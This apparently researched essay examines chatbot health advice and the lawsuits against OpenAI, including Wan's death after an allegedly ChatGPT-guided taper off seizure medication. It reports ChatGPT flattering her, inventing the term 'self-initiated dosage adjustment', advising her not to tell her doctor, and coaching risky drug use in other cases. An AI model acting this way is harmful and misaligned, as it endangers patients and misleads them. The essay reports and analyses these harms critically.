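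WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days and later sped it up. The suit alleges that she had seizures as the dose fell, that ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery, and that it once advised her not to tell her doctor. 凤凰网's *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026) reports that after she had stopped the drug completely, she asked whether to restart it and taper more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. She died on February 12, 2026, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

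The New York Times reviewed the logs and found that she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. If all of these came after she first asked in January, she averaged nearly four a day. ChatGPT occasionally gave her the right advice, which was to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of its replies didn't, whereas a printed leaflet would have contained the same warning each time she read it.

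The logs also include an earlier exchange that combined agreement with fabrication. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Wan asked whether she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT replied that she could "absolutely do that" and called it a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". It said some doctors tacitly permitted this, especially for patients like her. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard the term. A web search might have shown her that nobody used it.

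The log is strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but not of the cause of her death. The family's account is medically plausible, because stopping a drug that controls seizures can bring them back, and frequent seizures raise the risk of sudden death in epilepsy. But Wan's epilepsy had been severe for years, and people with severe epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine. No court has yet ruled on whether the advice contributed to her death. OpenAI responded that it had withdrawn the model involved and that its newer models had improved.

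Patients stopped drugs on their own, and swapped schedules for doing so on forums, long before chatbots existed. Chatbots add a plan that fits one person's tablets, deadlines and fears, and that changes as the person reports back. Doctors provide good plans of this kind, so the same ability could help someone take a medicine correctly. It also makes dangerous self-treatment easier to carry out, but the evidence so far consists of individual cases.

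### Months with the same chatbot

Most experiments on chatbots last a few minutes, but an illness can last for years. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks. The patients kept a daily diary of how they used chatbots for their health, and then the researchers interviewed them.

Patients used the chatbot for much more than looking up symptoms. They asked it for help with decisions about their care, prepared for conversations with doctors, and had it explain medical jargon afterwards. They sometimes used what they learned to negotiate with clinicians. They also used the chatbot for comfort and company. One patient with a perforated eardrum used it in different ways as the illness went on. Cao and colleagues conclude that this use gave patients more of a say in their care and changed how much they trusted and deferred to their doctors.

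Patients also used search engines to prepare questions and look up terms. A page of search results is less suited to giving emotional support, though patients' forums have offered it for decades. But other forum members can object when someone posts bad advice.

The patients described real benefits, but the study can't show whether anyone made better decisions or recovered sooner. It had no comparison group, and four weeks covers only part of many illnesses. The researchers also rightly told participants at the start that chatbots supplement medical care and don't replace it, which probably made these patients more careful than people who start using chatbots on their own.

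The shift in power between patients and doctors could be good or bad. In the Polish survey, some respondents said that after using AI they had questioned a doctor's recommendations or asked for more tests or a second opinion. Patients may do this because they have caught a mistake, or because they are anxious or have been misled, and the survey didn't establish which requests were justified. Women reported more anxiety and more such requests than men did.

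Wan's case is an extreme example of long use. She exchanged more than 270,000 messages with ChatGPT over three years, and by 2025 was exchanging more than 1,500 a week. She told it that she saw it as a friend, and she called her parents less often over that period. The family's lawyer told reporters that the model used what she had told it to present itself as a warm and knowledgeable guide. But she was also largely housebound for fear of having a seizure in public, so her isolation may have been as much a cause of her chatbot use as a result of it.

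Memory and uploaded records could increase both the benefits and the risks. A chatbot with access to a patient's kidney results may avoid suggesting a drug that would harm her, and one with her medication list can check for interactions. But more information doesn't help if the system gives too much weight to the wrong part of it. In the ChatGPT Health test, extra measurements greatly reduced needless recommendations to see a doctor, but in one scenario they also made the crisis-line banner disappear.

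A chatbot's memory may also carry old mistakes into later conversations. Suppose a man guesses that he gets migraines and tells a chatbot so in March. In September he asks about a terrible headache, and the chatbot treats migraine as part of his medical history. He may not notice that the diagnosis was his own. Both he and the chatbot would be anchoring on his guess, and a doctor's notes can preserve a mistake in the same way. The risk is plausible, but no study appears to have compared the same patients' questions with and without a chatbot's memory.

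Search histories are only a weak precedent for harm from long use of a chatbot. Philipp and White found a small link between people's past searches and how worrying their results were, but a results page contains no reference to last month's conversation and no claim to know the reader. Harm from long use would therefore be largely new. It is also mostly unproven, and the evidence for benefits comes from patients' own accounts.

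### Mistakes that nobody else can see

A chatbot's mistake is harder for other people to catch than a false web page, because it usually appears once, on one person's screen. The patient may not recognise the mistake, and nobody else knows it exists. A false web page is public, so a doctor can complain about it, a journalist can rebut it, and a search engine can rank it lower. Researchers could also measure how often search results favoured useless treatments by entering the same queries and counting the pages.

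In the bromide case, the doctors had to guess at the exchange and test an old model to see whether their guess was plausible. In Wan's case, reporters could reconstruct the advice only because they had obtained the complete record. Most patients who are harmed will not bring a transcript to hospital, and they may have deleted it or be too embarrassed to show it.

A chatbot company is better placed to spot harm than a search company. A search engine records a click on a page about lamotrigine, but a chatbot company may hold the question, the answer and the patient's later report of a seizure. Microsoft researchers studied half a million Copilot conversations and showed that a company can learn from such records with names removed. Outsiders mostly rely on what the company chooses to publish. The clearest new problem here is that errors can leave no public trace, although this makes harm harder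 to find and fix more than it adds a separate way of causing it.

A single system's error can also reach many people. Suppose 10,000 patients ask the same question and each gets advice from a different doctor, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake. About 100 patients will be misled, and almost always between 70 and 130. If they all ask one chatbot instead, and it has a 1% chance of being wrong about this question for everybody, the average is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

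Real chatbots fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary but some weaknesses persist. Most of the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed were asthma cases, and it missed them across many versions of the patient. A weakness like that could mislead similar patients everywhere until the company changes the model.

Search also carried this risk of concentration, because most people who type a common query see the same top result, and a bad page in first place could mislead many of them. A chatbot company can also correct an error for everyone at once. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, from ChatGPT the day after her death, under a plan it had already announced. Critics had long complained that this model flattered users and encouraged emotional attachment. Whether the risk is larger now depends on how many people use the same few models and how quickly companies find the faults.

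### What the lawsuits allege

Wan's parents are among several families and patients suing OpenAI over medical advice. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, who died in May 2025 at 19. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. He had also drunk alcohol, and the suit says the combination killed him.

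In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the parents' lawyers go further and allege that ChatGPT encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for several months. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a demand that OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health until independent testing shows it is safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health after Nelson's death, so his case is not evidence of how that product performs.

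Two other plaintiffs survived. One, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

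David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his allegations that the chatbot helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Someone whose mental health is already getting worse may start to use a chatbot more, so the order of events doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused his problems.

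On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states argue OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. This is in effect a legal claim about sycophancy, though medical advice is only one part of the suits, which focus heavily on children.

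OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. In its published statement, OpenAI concentrated on young users and did not answer the claim about medical advice in any detail. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states respond that the current version isn't clearly safer.

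A complaint is one side's account. The plaintiff's lawyers choose the most damaging parts of a long record, and OpenAI has good reason to emphasise the rest. A settlement wouldn't show that the advice caused the injury. A judge can dismiss a case on purely legal grounds, so a dismissal wouldn't show that the advice was safe.

### Why cases don't give a rate

To estimate how often chatbot advice injures people, researchers would need to know this:

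Rate of harm = people whom the advice injured ÷ people who received health advice

Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*. Nobody knows how many of them are harmed, so dividing a handful of lawsuits by that figure would give a tiny and meaningless rate.

The number of known cases can be far lower than the number of people injured. A person who stayed at home with a heart attack may have told nobody that a chatbot had reassured him. Even a doctor who suspects a link has little reason to write it up unless the case is strange, and poisoning with a largely forgotten sedative is much easier to publish than a late diagnosis of bowel cancer. Ten known cases would mean 20 serious injuries if one in two led to a published report or a lawsuit, but 100,000 if one in 10,000 did, and the cases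 alone don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

They can also overcount harm, because the same thing might have happened without the advice. The man who ate bromide was already determined to give up chloride. Nelson might have combined the same drugs anyway. Wan had strong reasons to reduce her dose, but she asked about her concerns 158 times, so she was plainly still undecided, and a firm answer might have changed what she did. A court has to judge whether the advice made a difference for one person, while a researcher who wants a rate has to judge this for everyone who received the advice, usually by comparing them with similar people who didn't.

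Changes in the number of cases are no better as a guide. A rise in lawsuits could mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that publicity about one suit led other families to check their relatives' conversations. Benefits rarely appear in such records, because people don't sue when a chatbot correctly tells them to call an ambulance.

Cases also become public late. The doctors who reported the bromide poisoning tested an already outdated model, and Wan's parents sued more than eight months after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. Even a complete count of past injuries would therefore include some from chatbots that people no longer use.
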